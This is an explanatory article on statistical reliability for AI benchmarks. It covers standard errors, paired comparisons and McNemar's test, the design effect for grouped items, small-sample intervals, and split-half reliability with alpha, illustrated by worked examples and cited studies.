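# Measuring an AI benchmark's reliability before comparing models on it

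## What it means for a benchmark to be reliable

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run a model on it and report one score, usually the percentage correct. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them. Like any measurement, a score contains error. It would have come out a little higher or lower with different questions of the same kind, or on a second run of the same model. A benchmark is reliable to the extent that the differences it shows between models would still appear if the test were repeated in either of these ways. Reliability matters most when two models have close scores, because a gap of a point or two may reflect a real difference or only measurement error.

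### From questions to a score

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, an item is a grade-school word problem scored by exact match, meaning that the model's answer has to equal the official one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. It also found that 17.1% relied at least partly on a judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Some benchmarks use both methods.

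A response matrix is a table of every model's results on every item, with one row per model and one column per item. Each entry is usually one for a pass or zero for a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists dozens of these matrices. One has 134 rows and 500 columns and covers SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair reported faults in real software projects. Each of its rows represents a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts, so the scores are for the two combined.

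Safety benchmarks have the same form. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and recorded a 1 wherever a model gave the response the benchmark rewards. On most of the benchmarks, the rewarded response was to refuse a harmful request, but on one it was to answer a harmless request that looked harmful.

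A model's score is the average of its row. This treats every item as equally informative about ability, an assumption that evaluators rarely state, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*. An item that every model passes, or every model fails, adds the same amount to every score, so it gives no information about how the models differ. Rivera and colleagues removed such items before their analysis. If all the models pass the same 400 of 500 items, any difference in their scores comes from the other 100.

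### The stable part and the error

The simplest way to reason about a score is to split it in two:

$$X = T + E$$

Here $X$ is the score that someone observed, $T$ is the average the model would reach over a great many repetitions of the measurement, and $E$ is whatever pushed this particular result above or below that average. Nobody ever sees $T$ directly. But across a group of models it is possible to estimate how much of the spread in scores comes from $T$ and how much from $E$, and reliability is the stable share:

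$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of } T}{\text{variance of } T + \text{variance of } E}$$

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, define reliability as the share of the differences between models' scores that would reappear if the measurement were repeated. It runs from 0, where the differences are all error, to 1, where there is no error.

By this formula, a benchmark's reliability depends on which models are tested as well as on the error in their scores. Suppose the typical error in a score is 2 percentage points, and the models range from very weak to very strong, so that their stable scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 10 points. Reliability is then 100/(100 + 4), or about 0.96. For a handful of leading models whose stable scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same benchmark with the same error has a reliability of 4/(4 + 4),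 or 0.5. A reliability figure should therefore always be reported with a description of the model pool, the set of models whose answers went into the calculation.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that marks short answers against ten-point checklists and gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, the error rate measured for a real judge. With that error rate fixed, a standard reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. The simulation compared answers rather than models, but the arithmetic is the same. Medical researchers know this problem too. *We need to talk about reliability* notes that even an extremely accurate measure cannot meaningfully distinguish individuals whose scores are almost identical. So a coefficient of 0.96 from a pool of a hundred assorted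 models is good evidence that the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, but very little evidence that it can separate the top two.

### Reliability and validity

A benchmark is reliable if its measurements repeat. Discussions of benchmarks often confuse this with validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what people say it measures, for instance whether a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is evidence of reasoning. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because it gives the same reading every time in the same conditions, even though the reading is wrong.

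A benchmark can be highly reliable without being valid. If some models saw the questions during training and others did not, the first group will score higher every time the test is repeated, so a reliability coefficient of 0.95 could reflect a very dependable measurement of which models had seen the answers. An unreliable benchmark can't be valid, however, just as a thermometer whose readings vary at random can't measure temperature. Reliability is therefore the weaker requirement. It is also better understood. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* describes the tools for it as excellent, while validity requires subject knowledge and theoretical commitments that no statistical procedure can supply.

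### Chance error and systematic error

The jumpy thermometer and the one that reads high also differ in whether averaging makes them more accurate. Averaging a hundred independent readings from the jumpy thermometer reduces the typical error to a tenth of that of a single reading, because the errors go in either direction and partly cancel. This is called chance error. The thermometer that reads high has systematic error, which has a consistent direction, so the average of a hundred readings is still two degrees too high.

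Zhu studied a real judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose errors were systematic. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that answers had missed but rejected only 0.1% of the points they had made. On average, its scores were 0.46 points too high out of ten. Marking ten times as many answers would make the inflated average more precise but would not lower it. Reliability coefficients don't reveal systematic errors either. A judge that favours whichever of two answers it reads first will do so consistently, and a second judge with the same bias will agree with it.

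Five sources account for most of the error in benchmark scores:

- The choice of questions matters because the items are a sample from a much larger set that would have served equally well, and another sample would suit some models better and others worse.
- Repeated runs differ because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can pass an item today and fail it tomorrow.
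- The prompt format, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the answer options, can change which items a model passes even when the meaning stays the same.
- The grader, whether a person or a judge, can misread an answer, or can be stricter with some models than with others.
- Wrong keys, items whose official answer is incorrect or indefensible as the only right one, cost a model points for being right.

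Each of these can be a chance or a systematic error, depending on how the evaluation is run. If an evaluator uses one prompt throughout, that prompt affects every item, and adding items will not reduce its effect. With twenty different prompts, the effects at least partly cancel. Jo and Wilson make this objection to the $X = T + E$ model, which assumes that errors average to zero and are unrelated to ability. They argue that this may be reasonable for people sitting an exam, but that the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context push AI models in consistent directions. Their own version of the model adds a separate term for each of these effects and assumes that the effects of phrasing cancel over the whole range of natural phrasings. An evaluator who has tried only one phrasing cannot rely on that assumption.

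### When an error drops out of a comparison

For comparing models, some systematic error is harmless. The thermometer that reads two degrees high will still show which of two rooms is warmer, and by how much. Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the systematic errors in the scores of models A and B. The observed gap, leaving chance aside, is then

$$X_A - X_B = (T_A - T_B) + (c_A - c_B)$$

If a generous prompt raises both models' scores by three points, the last bracketed term is zero and the gap between the models doesn't change. The individual scores are still too high, which matters when comparing them with a fixed pass mark. If the prompt raises B's score by three points but not A's, the gap shifts three points in B's favour, and adding more test items won't correct it.

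Li and Ni found that the ranking of two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, reversed on the 2,365 science questions of ARC-Easy when the prompt included solved examples. Qwen trailed Llama by 3.8 percentage points with no examples and led by 16.6 with two examples before each question. Each figure is an average over 16 combinations of wording and option order, so an unlucky phrasing doesn't explain the reversal. The layout of the prompt contributed substantially. Llama's score dropped when the examples were in the same block of text as the question, but not when Li and Ni supplied them as earlier turns of a chat. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which hides the reversal.

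### Where the methods come from

Schools and examination boards faced these problems long before AI researchers did, because a pupil's mark also depends on which questions come up and who marks the answers. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, is based on splitting a score into a true score and an error. In 1904, Charles Spearman published a way to correct correlations for measurement error. Later work in educational testing added item response theory, which models each item separately instead of working from total scores.

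AI researchers adopted these tools late. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor and colleagues, 2016) brought item response theory to the testing of language-processing systems, using people's answers to estimate each item's properties. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania and colleagues, 2021) credits a 2019 study by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues with the idea of using models' own answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reported that researchers had still rarely used psychometric methods to check the questions in AI benchmarks. Nearly all AI evaluations rest on classical test theory anyway because they average correct answers, as Jo and Wilson observe, but evaluators have mostly left out the theory's error term.

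### Two models, two points apart

If model A scores 80% on a 500-item benchmark and model B scores 78%, A has passed 400 items and B has passed 390, a difference of ten. What would someone need to know before saying that A is better?

A claim that one model is better than another needs to specify what it is better at. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The selection of items is a source of error only when a claim extends beyond those items, as most people's claims do when they quote a score. NIST notes in *New Report*, a summary of that work, that two models can differ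 significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The two percentages also don't show how the models' passes overlap. A might have passed everything B passed plus ten more items, or A might have passed 60 items that B failed while B passed 50 that A failed. Each model's average is the same in both cases, but the first looks like a consistent advantage and the second looks like getting 60 heads in 110 coin tosses. Only the response matrix distinguishes the two cases, which is one reason to publish it, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) urges.

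Other parts of the procedure could also explain the gap. A second run might turn some of A's passes into failures, and another prompt format might help B more than A. If a judge marked the answers, it might favor A's style. Ten items are 2% of the benchmark, so a few wrong answer keys could produce the gap if most of them counted against B. A high reliability coefficient from a broad model pool would not rule out any of these explanations, because it reflects the spread of the pool as much as the precision of the test.

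Published results seldom include the information readers need to answer these questions. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers and found that only 16.0% used an uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

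## How much a score depends on which questions were chosen

On another 500 equally suitable questions, models A and B would probably not have scored exactly 80% and 78%, and B might have scored higher than A. This variation is called question noise, and the standard error is its typical size. The usual source for calculating it on language models is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which takes its formulas from experiment design and the social sciences. The formulas assume that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from an unseen, unlimited population of questions. A model's true score is then the average it would get over that whole population.

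### The standard error of one score

Let $p$ be a model's true score, written as a fraction. An item drawn at random gives a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a result is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows $p$, so evaluators use the observed score instead. This gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 500}$, or 1.8 percentage points, for model A and 1.9 points for model B. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve, and about 95% of draws fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score. The 95% confidence interval for A therefore runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

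When each model answers each item only once, this figure includes run noise as well as question noise. Whether a model passes depends on both the item and luck in that run, and Miller shows that the two variances add.

### From one score to a gap

If the two models' results were unrelated, the variances of their scores would add too:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

That comes to 2.6 points, so the 2-point gap is only 0.8 standard errors. This is the right calculation when the models answered different items from the same population. But A and B answered the same 500 items, and the response matrix shows where they differed. Suppose it looks like this:

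| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 360 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 70 |

A paired comparison works on the difference at each item, which is +1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 everywhere else. Write $b$ for the 40 items that A alone passed and $c$ for the 30 that B alone passed. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

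This gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The gap is now 1.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +5.3 points. This interval is narrower than the unpaired one but still includes zero.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail the same items. If their failures were unrelated, two models with these scores would disagree on about 166 of the 500 items, but A and B disagree on 70. When the sample includes many hard items, both scores fall and the gap between them hardly changes. The paired variance is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice the covariance of the scores, which is large when the models fail the same items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models with their compressed versions, notes that the paired spread depends on how often two models disagree, not on how hard the benchmark is.

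The same 2-point gap can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on which items each model passed. If A had passed everything B passed plus ten more items, the standard error of the gap would be 0.6 points, and the gap would be more than three standard errors. With 60 items that only A passed and 50 that only B passed, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the gap would be a little under one standard error.

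Readers often have only the two models' percentages, without the response matrix needed to calculate the paired error of the gap between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this error is usually close to the ordinary error of a single score, so readers can use the single-score error as a rough substitute. Here the substitute would have been 1.8 points, and the actual paired error was 1.7.

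### McNemar's test

The 430 items on which A and B got the same result carry no information about which model is better. McNemar's test, published in 1947, sets them aside. If the models were equally good, each of the 70 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{10^2}{70} \approx 1.43$$

If the two models were equally good, their 70 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 about 28% of the time. To reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level, which requires a chi-squared statistic of at least 3.84, A would have needed to win the disagreements by 44 to 26, a 3.6-point lead in score.

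A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equal. To test for equivalence, the evaluator must first choose a margin small enough to ignore, then check whether the whole 90% interval for the gap lies inside it. With a margin of 2 points, A and B fail this test too, because their interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7. Five hundred items are therefore too few to show either that A is better or that the two models are equivalent.

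### The smallest gap a benchmark can detect

An evaluator can work out before running anything whether a benchmark is large enough. The minimum detectable gap is the true difference that would come out significant with a stated probability, usually 80%, which statisticians call the power of the test:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE_{\text{paired}}$$

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra distance needed for the observed gap to exceed it in 80% of draws. For A and B, $\delta$ is about 4.7 points. A true gap of 3.3 points would still come out significant about half the time, and a true gap of 2 points about 22% of the time.

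Solving the same equation for $n$ gives the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the item-by-item differences, 0.14 in this example. Detecting a 2-point gap takes about 2,700 items, more than five times as many as the benchmark has. The unpaired formula gives about 6,500. In an example with no run noise, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and on that basis suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

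How much pairing reduces the number of items needed depends on the models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the paired and unpaired calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.) Kotawala also notes that several standard power calculators return the number of items for a single model's score, so a user who adjusts that number for the correlation between the models can easily end up with half the items needed. In Kotawala's example, with scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this mistake gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

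The smallest detectable gap can vary widely between comparisons on the same benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tested several additions to a video question-answering system on 200 items. When one addition changed how the system picks video frames, the two versions disagreed on 35 items, and the smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points. Changes that added evidence to the prompt altered the result on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items, for which the formula gives a gap of 3.1 to 5.4 points. A 3-point gain from one of those changes is therefore better evidence of improvement than a 3.5-point gain from the change to frame selection.

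*PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark for systems that route requests, is one of the few benchmark papers that publish this calculation. At a stricter 1% significance level, any two of its five best fine-tuned systems would have to differ by at least 3.6 points on the 322 test items to be told apart, but the largest gap among the five was 2.8. Each language has about 26 items. Two systems that disagree on a quarter of those would need to be 34 points apart, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

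### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas treat each item as a separate draw, which is often untrue. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong together. A second question on the same passage then adds less information than a question on a new one. For groups of $m$ items each, survey statisticians multiply the variance of the score by the design effect:

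$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results across groups, and 1 if all the items in a group pass or fail together. Suppose the 500 items were ten questions on each of 50 passages, with $\rho = 0.2$. The design effect would be 2.8, and A's standard error would rise from 1.8 to 3.0 points, about what 180 independent items would give.

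Real groups vary in size. For these, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group. On DROP, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.62 against 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping made little difference (0.51 against 0.46). The error for the gap between two models comes from the same calculation, applied to the difference between their scores on each item. A passage then increases the error only if it is harder for one model than for the other.

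A score's reliability can depend more on how the questions are grouped than on how many there are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, whose problems are variants of a limited set of templates, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% confidence interval was about equally wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

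Corrections based on the groups in the benchmark work poorly when there are few groups. Qiu tried resampling whole groups to obtain an interval, and with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, which takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, the intervals were right 53% of the time for sets of 40 tasks from two repositories. They were never right for sets from one repository, because the differences between repositories can't be estimated from only one. Qiu therefore proposes estimating $\rho$ from other systems' published results on the same benchmark. Intervals widened in this way were right 94% to 95% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. The repositories there are fairly alike (the median $\rho$ was 0.034), but 40 tasks from two of them still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

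What should count as a group depends on the claim being made. Qiu divided the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 58% of the time when each draw took whole combinations, so that the mix changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed. Subjects therefore add error only if the claim extends to other subjects. Kotawala treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, as groups, which leaves more neighbouring models on its leaderboard indistinguishable. That is right for a claim about knowledge in general, but too strict for a claim about those 14 subjects.

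### Benchmarks with few items

The normal curve is an approximation that improves with the number of items, and many benchmarks of difficult or specialized tasks have only a few dozen. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes how intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) fail on small benchmarks. If a model passes all 20 items of a benchmark, the observed score $p$ is 1, the formula $p(1-p)/n$ gives a variance of zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. If the model passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, which extends above the maximum possible score. Both faults come from estimating the variance from the score itself, which makes the variance too small when the score is close to either end of the scale.

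Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true scores they had set, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. At 100 items, the 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained it 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that was larger on smaller benchmarks. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times, did no better.

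For a single score, they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval asks which true scores are compatible with the observed one, and uses the variance that each candidate score would imply:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 it runs from 76% to 99%. The other replacement is Bayesian. It assumes that every true score is equally likely, then updates on the results, and it gives nearly the same interval for 20 out of 20. At 500 items the choice of method hardly matters. A's Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, within a quarter of a point of the normal interval at each end.

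There is less agreement about paired gaps. Bowyer and colleagues also propose a Bayesian method for these. They propose another for grouped items, where they found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Their main simulations somewhat favour these methods, because the true scores came from the distribution the Bayesian calculation assumes, but the methods mostly held up when the researchers changed that distribution. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested a wider range of methods on simulated and real results with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo also recommends Wilson for one score, but for a paired gap prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which had better worst-case accuracy than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. Bonett–Price adds one to each of the counts $b$ and $c$ and two to $n$ before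 applying the usual formula. If two models agree on all 30 items, the usual formula gives a gap of zero with a margin of error of zero, while Bonett–Price gives zero plus or minus 8.7 points. Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. None of the bootstrap intervals tested on paired pass-or-fail data reached its stated accuracy, even at 100 items.

McNemar's test also has an exact version for small samples, which computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious and favoured the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Arawjo's simulations also support the mid-p version. If A wins seven disagreements and B wins one, the exact test gives a probability of 0.070 and the mid-p test gives 0.039, on opposite sides of the usual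 0.05 threshold. For the 40-to-30 split, the two tests give 0.28 and 0.24, which lead to the same conclusion.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of items above which the normal approximation is safe. In a paired comparison, the relevant number is how many items the two models disagree on, rather than the total. If two strong models disagree on only a dozen of 500 items, the comparison effectively rests on those dozen, and the small-sample methods apply.

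### When the items are the whole target

Some statisticians would object to attributing any question noise to a score on a complete benchmark. Economists have the same dispute. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) consider a researcher who has data on all 50 US states and compares the average outcome in two groups of them. Because the researcher has observed every state, the difference is known exactly and its standard error should be zero. Reporting a positive standard error implies that the states are a sample from a larger population of possible states, which few researchers could describe. Abadie and colleagues recommend deciding which quantity is of interest before choosing a method of inference.

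On this view, A's ten-item lead over B on the 500 items is fixed and needs no hypothesis test. Kotawala accepts this if the items are not assumed to come from a larger population. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how to shorten benchmarks, also treats the response matrix as fixed, so the only error comes from running some of the items instead of all of them. The standard error is therefore zero for an evaluator who runs all 500 items, and about 29% smaller than the ordinary formula gives for one who estimates the full score from a random 250.

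Scores on a fixed set of items still vary between runs. Keller and colleagues call performance on exactly these items benchmark accuracy, and show that the ordinary standard error is too large for it because it includes variation from the choice of items. The interval for benchmark accuracy should reflect only how much the results change between runs. To find out whether A is 2 points better on these items, the evaluator should therefore run the same 500 again, rather than expand the set to the 2,700 that would settle the question if the items were a sample.

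Wang argues that most evaluations are about an underlying ability, so question noise has to count. That is usually right, because someone who chooses A over B for programming work will not be giving it the 500 tasks in the benchmark. The exception is when the benchmark's questions are the only ones that matter. Wang gives the example of a driving-theory test whose questions are all public, and a company might also have a fixed list of tasks that it wants a model to do.

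The harder problem for the sampling view is that almost nobody draws benchmark items at random from a defined population. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists random sampling from an underlying population among the conditions that can justify generalizing from a test score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, suggest meeting this condition by letting the curator's choices define the population. The items are then independent draws from the questions that this curator might have written. That makes the formulas valid, but the standard error estimates only how much the score would change if the same people built the benchmark again in the same way. It doesn't cover the difference between their questions and the ones users ask. For a claim about programming in general, the 1.7 points of uncertainty between A and B is therefore an underestimate, and the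 response matrix doesn't contain the data needed to correct it.

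## Splitting the questions in half and comparing the scores

The standard error of the gap between A and B applies only to those two models. A leaderboard ranks dozens, and its readers also want to know how much of the whole ranking would stay the same with different questions. The most direct check would be to build a second benchmark of the same kind and see whether it ranks the models in the same order. Few evaluators have the resources to do that, but anyone with the response matrix can split the existing benchmark in two and treat the halves as separate tests. Split-half reliability measures how well the halves agree.

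### The procedure

1. Divide the items at random into two equal halves.
2. Work out every model's score on each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of scores across the models. The correlation is 1 if both halves put the models in the same relative positions, and 0 if a model's score on one half is no guide to its score on the other.
4. Correct the correlation for length, because each half has only half as many items as the benchmark.
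5. Repeat with a few hundred other random divisions and average the results.

The correction in step 4 follows from the definition of reliability. Write $V_T$ for the variance of the models' stable scores and $V_E$ for the variance of the error in a score on one half. If the errors in the two halves are unrelated, the half-scores correlate at $r = V_T/(V_T + V_E)$. The full benchmark has twice as many items, so its error variance is $V_E/2$ and its reliability is

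$$\frac{V_T}{V_T + V_E/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If the halves correlate at 0.96, the full benchmark has a reliability of 0.98. A general version predicts what happens when a benchmark with reliability $r$ becomes $K$ times as long:

$$\frac{Kr}{1+(K-1)r}$$

In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-item benchmark has a reliability of 0.80. It would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200, if the new items are of the same kind.

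Many AI researchers correlate the models' ranks instead of their scores. The formula is then only approximate, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes.

### All the divisions at once

A small example shows how much the result can depend on a single division. Five models have answered four items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
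| **Model P** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Model Q** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Model R** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Model S** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Model T** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four items divide into two pairs in three ways. With items 1 and 2 in one half, the corrected reliability is 0.72. With items 1 and 3 together it is 0.88, and with items 1 and 4 together it is 0.83. A 500-item benchmark has far too many divisions to try them all, but Cronbach's alpha summarizes them in one calculation:

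$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the models' results on item $j$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their totals. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If models that pass one item tend to pass the others, the totals spread out further and alpha approaches 1.

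For pass-or-fail items, $\sigma_j^2$ is $p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of models that pass. Alpha is then called KR-20, after the twentieth formula in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson. In the example, the item variances add up to 0.8 and the totals have a variance of 2, so KR-20 is $\frac{4}{3}(1 - 0.8/2)$, or 0.80. Alpha is the average over all possible divisions, as textbooks often describe it, when each division is evaluated with a slightly different split-half formula that allows the two halves to have unequal spreads. That formula gives 0.72, 0.88 and 0.80 here, which average 0.80.

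Alpha assumes that every item is equally strongly related to ability. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that this is rarely true of AI benchmarks, where only a few items separate the leading models. When the assumption fails, alpha understates reliability, so the textbook recommends McDonald's omega, which estimates separately how strongly each item is related to ability.

Long benchmarks nearly always have a high alpha. If the items have similar variances, alpha depends only on their number and on $\bar r$, the average correlation between two items:

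$$\alpha \approx \frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

The ten checklist points in Zhu's study of a judge had an average correlation of only 0.098, which gives an alpha of 0.52. Five hundred items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.98. Even an average correlation of 0.02, which is close to zero, would give them an alpha of 0.91. A high alpha on a long benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the items all measure the same ability.

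### From a coefficient to points

The standard error of measurement converts a reliability coefficient $\rho$ into an error in score points:

$$SEM = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Suppose 100 models have taken the 500-item benchmark, their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, and scores on the two halves correlate at 0.96. The reliability is then 0.98, and the standard error of measurement is $8 \times \sqrt{0.02}$, or 1.1 points.

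The standard error of measurement is smaller than the 1.8-point standard error of A's score because it leaves out the variation from drawing an easy or hard set of items, which raises or lowers all the models' scores together. It is therefore the right error for comparing models, but it is too small for comparing one model with a fixed pass mark.

A gap between two models contains both models' errors, so its standard error is $1.1 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 1.6 points. The paired comparison of A and B gave 1.7. The two results are close because, when the coefficient is alpha, the squared error of a gap calculated this way equals the average squared paired error over all pairs of models in the pool. The paired error for the two models in question is still the better choice for anyone who has the response matrix, but a reader who has only a published coefficient and the spread of the scores can use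 the average. Here, two models need to be about 3.1 points apart for the gap to be significant at the 5% level, so A's 2-point lead is not significant even though the benchmark's reliability is 0.98.

### The same benchmark with a different model pool

Now keep only the ten leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the error is still 1.1 points, its variance is about 1.28, and the reliability is

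$$1 - \frac{1.28}{2^2} = 0.68$$

The halves would correlate at only about 0.52, although nothing about the benchmark has changed. (The error may also differ at the top of the scale, and item response theory gives a separate figure for each level of ability.)

A coefficient from ten models is also very imprecise. If the ten were a random sample of similar models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.52 would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. For a correlation of 0.96 among 100 models, it would run from 0.94 to 0.97.

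According to *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), psychologists treat reliability as a property of one use of a test on one group of people, not of the test itself. A reliability coefficient for an AI benchmark likewise applies only to the pool of models it was computed on, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues for leaderboards of AI agents. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured the effect of a narrow pool on judge-graded benchmarks. Among ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, and 15.7% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Shares like these usually describe single graded answers, so a total over many items is more reliable than they suggest. But Arena-Hard clearly separates these ten models better than MT-Bench does, and a coefficient from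 a broad pool could easily hide that difference.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, ran into the same problem when ranking judges. They measured how closely each judge's scores followed human ratings as an angle, with a smaller angle meaning closer agreement, and compared the rankings from random halves of the items 200 times. On 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, the order of five judges was similar in both halves. The correlation between halves was 0.96 for the quality of the answer, 0.97 for its language and 0.74 for whether it contained unsupported claims, though five judges are few for a correlation. On 405 answers to medical questions, the order of 40 judges in one half was unrelated to their order in the other.

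On the medical questions, the reliability is about zero because the 40 judges were too similar. The measurements were no noisier than in the first dataset. A judge's angle differed between halves by 2.2 degrees on average, compared with 2.3 to 2.5 degrees in the first dataset. The judges' angles had a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees, and the 95% interval for one judge was 6.3 degrees wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 degrees. Error alone could therefore produce all of the observed spread, so Mukherjee and colleagues do not rank those judges by angle. They could still show that six of the 40 agreed with the human ratings more than chance would explain, which is easier than showing which judge is best.

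### Published figures

Nearly every quantitative study in psychology reports a reliability coefficient. For standard AI capability benchmarks, published split-half or alpha figures are rare. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, provide some for five benchmarks, using models from a public leaderboard. They averaged rank correlations over ten random divisions. The right-hand column adds the Spearman–Brown correction, which is approximate here:

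| Benchmark | Correlation between halves | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.943 | 0.97 |
| ARC (science) | 0.968 | 0.98 |
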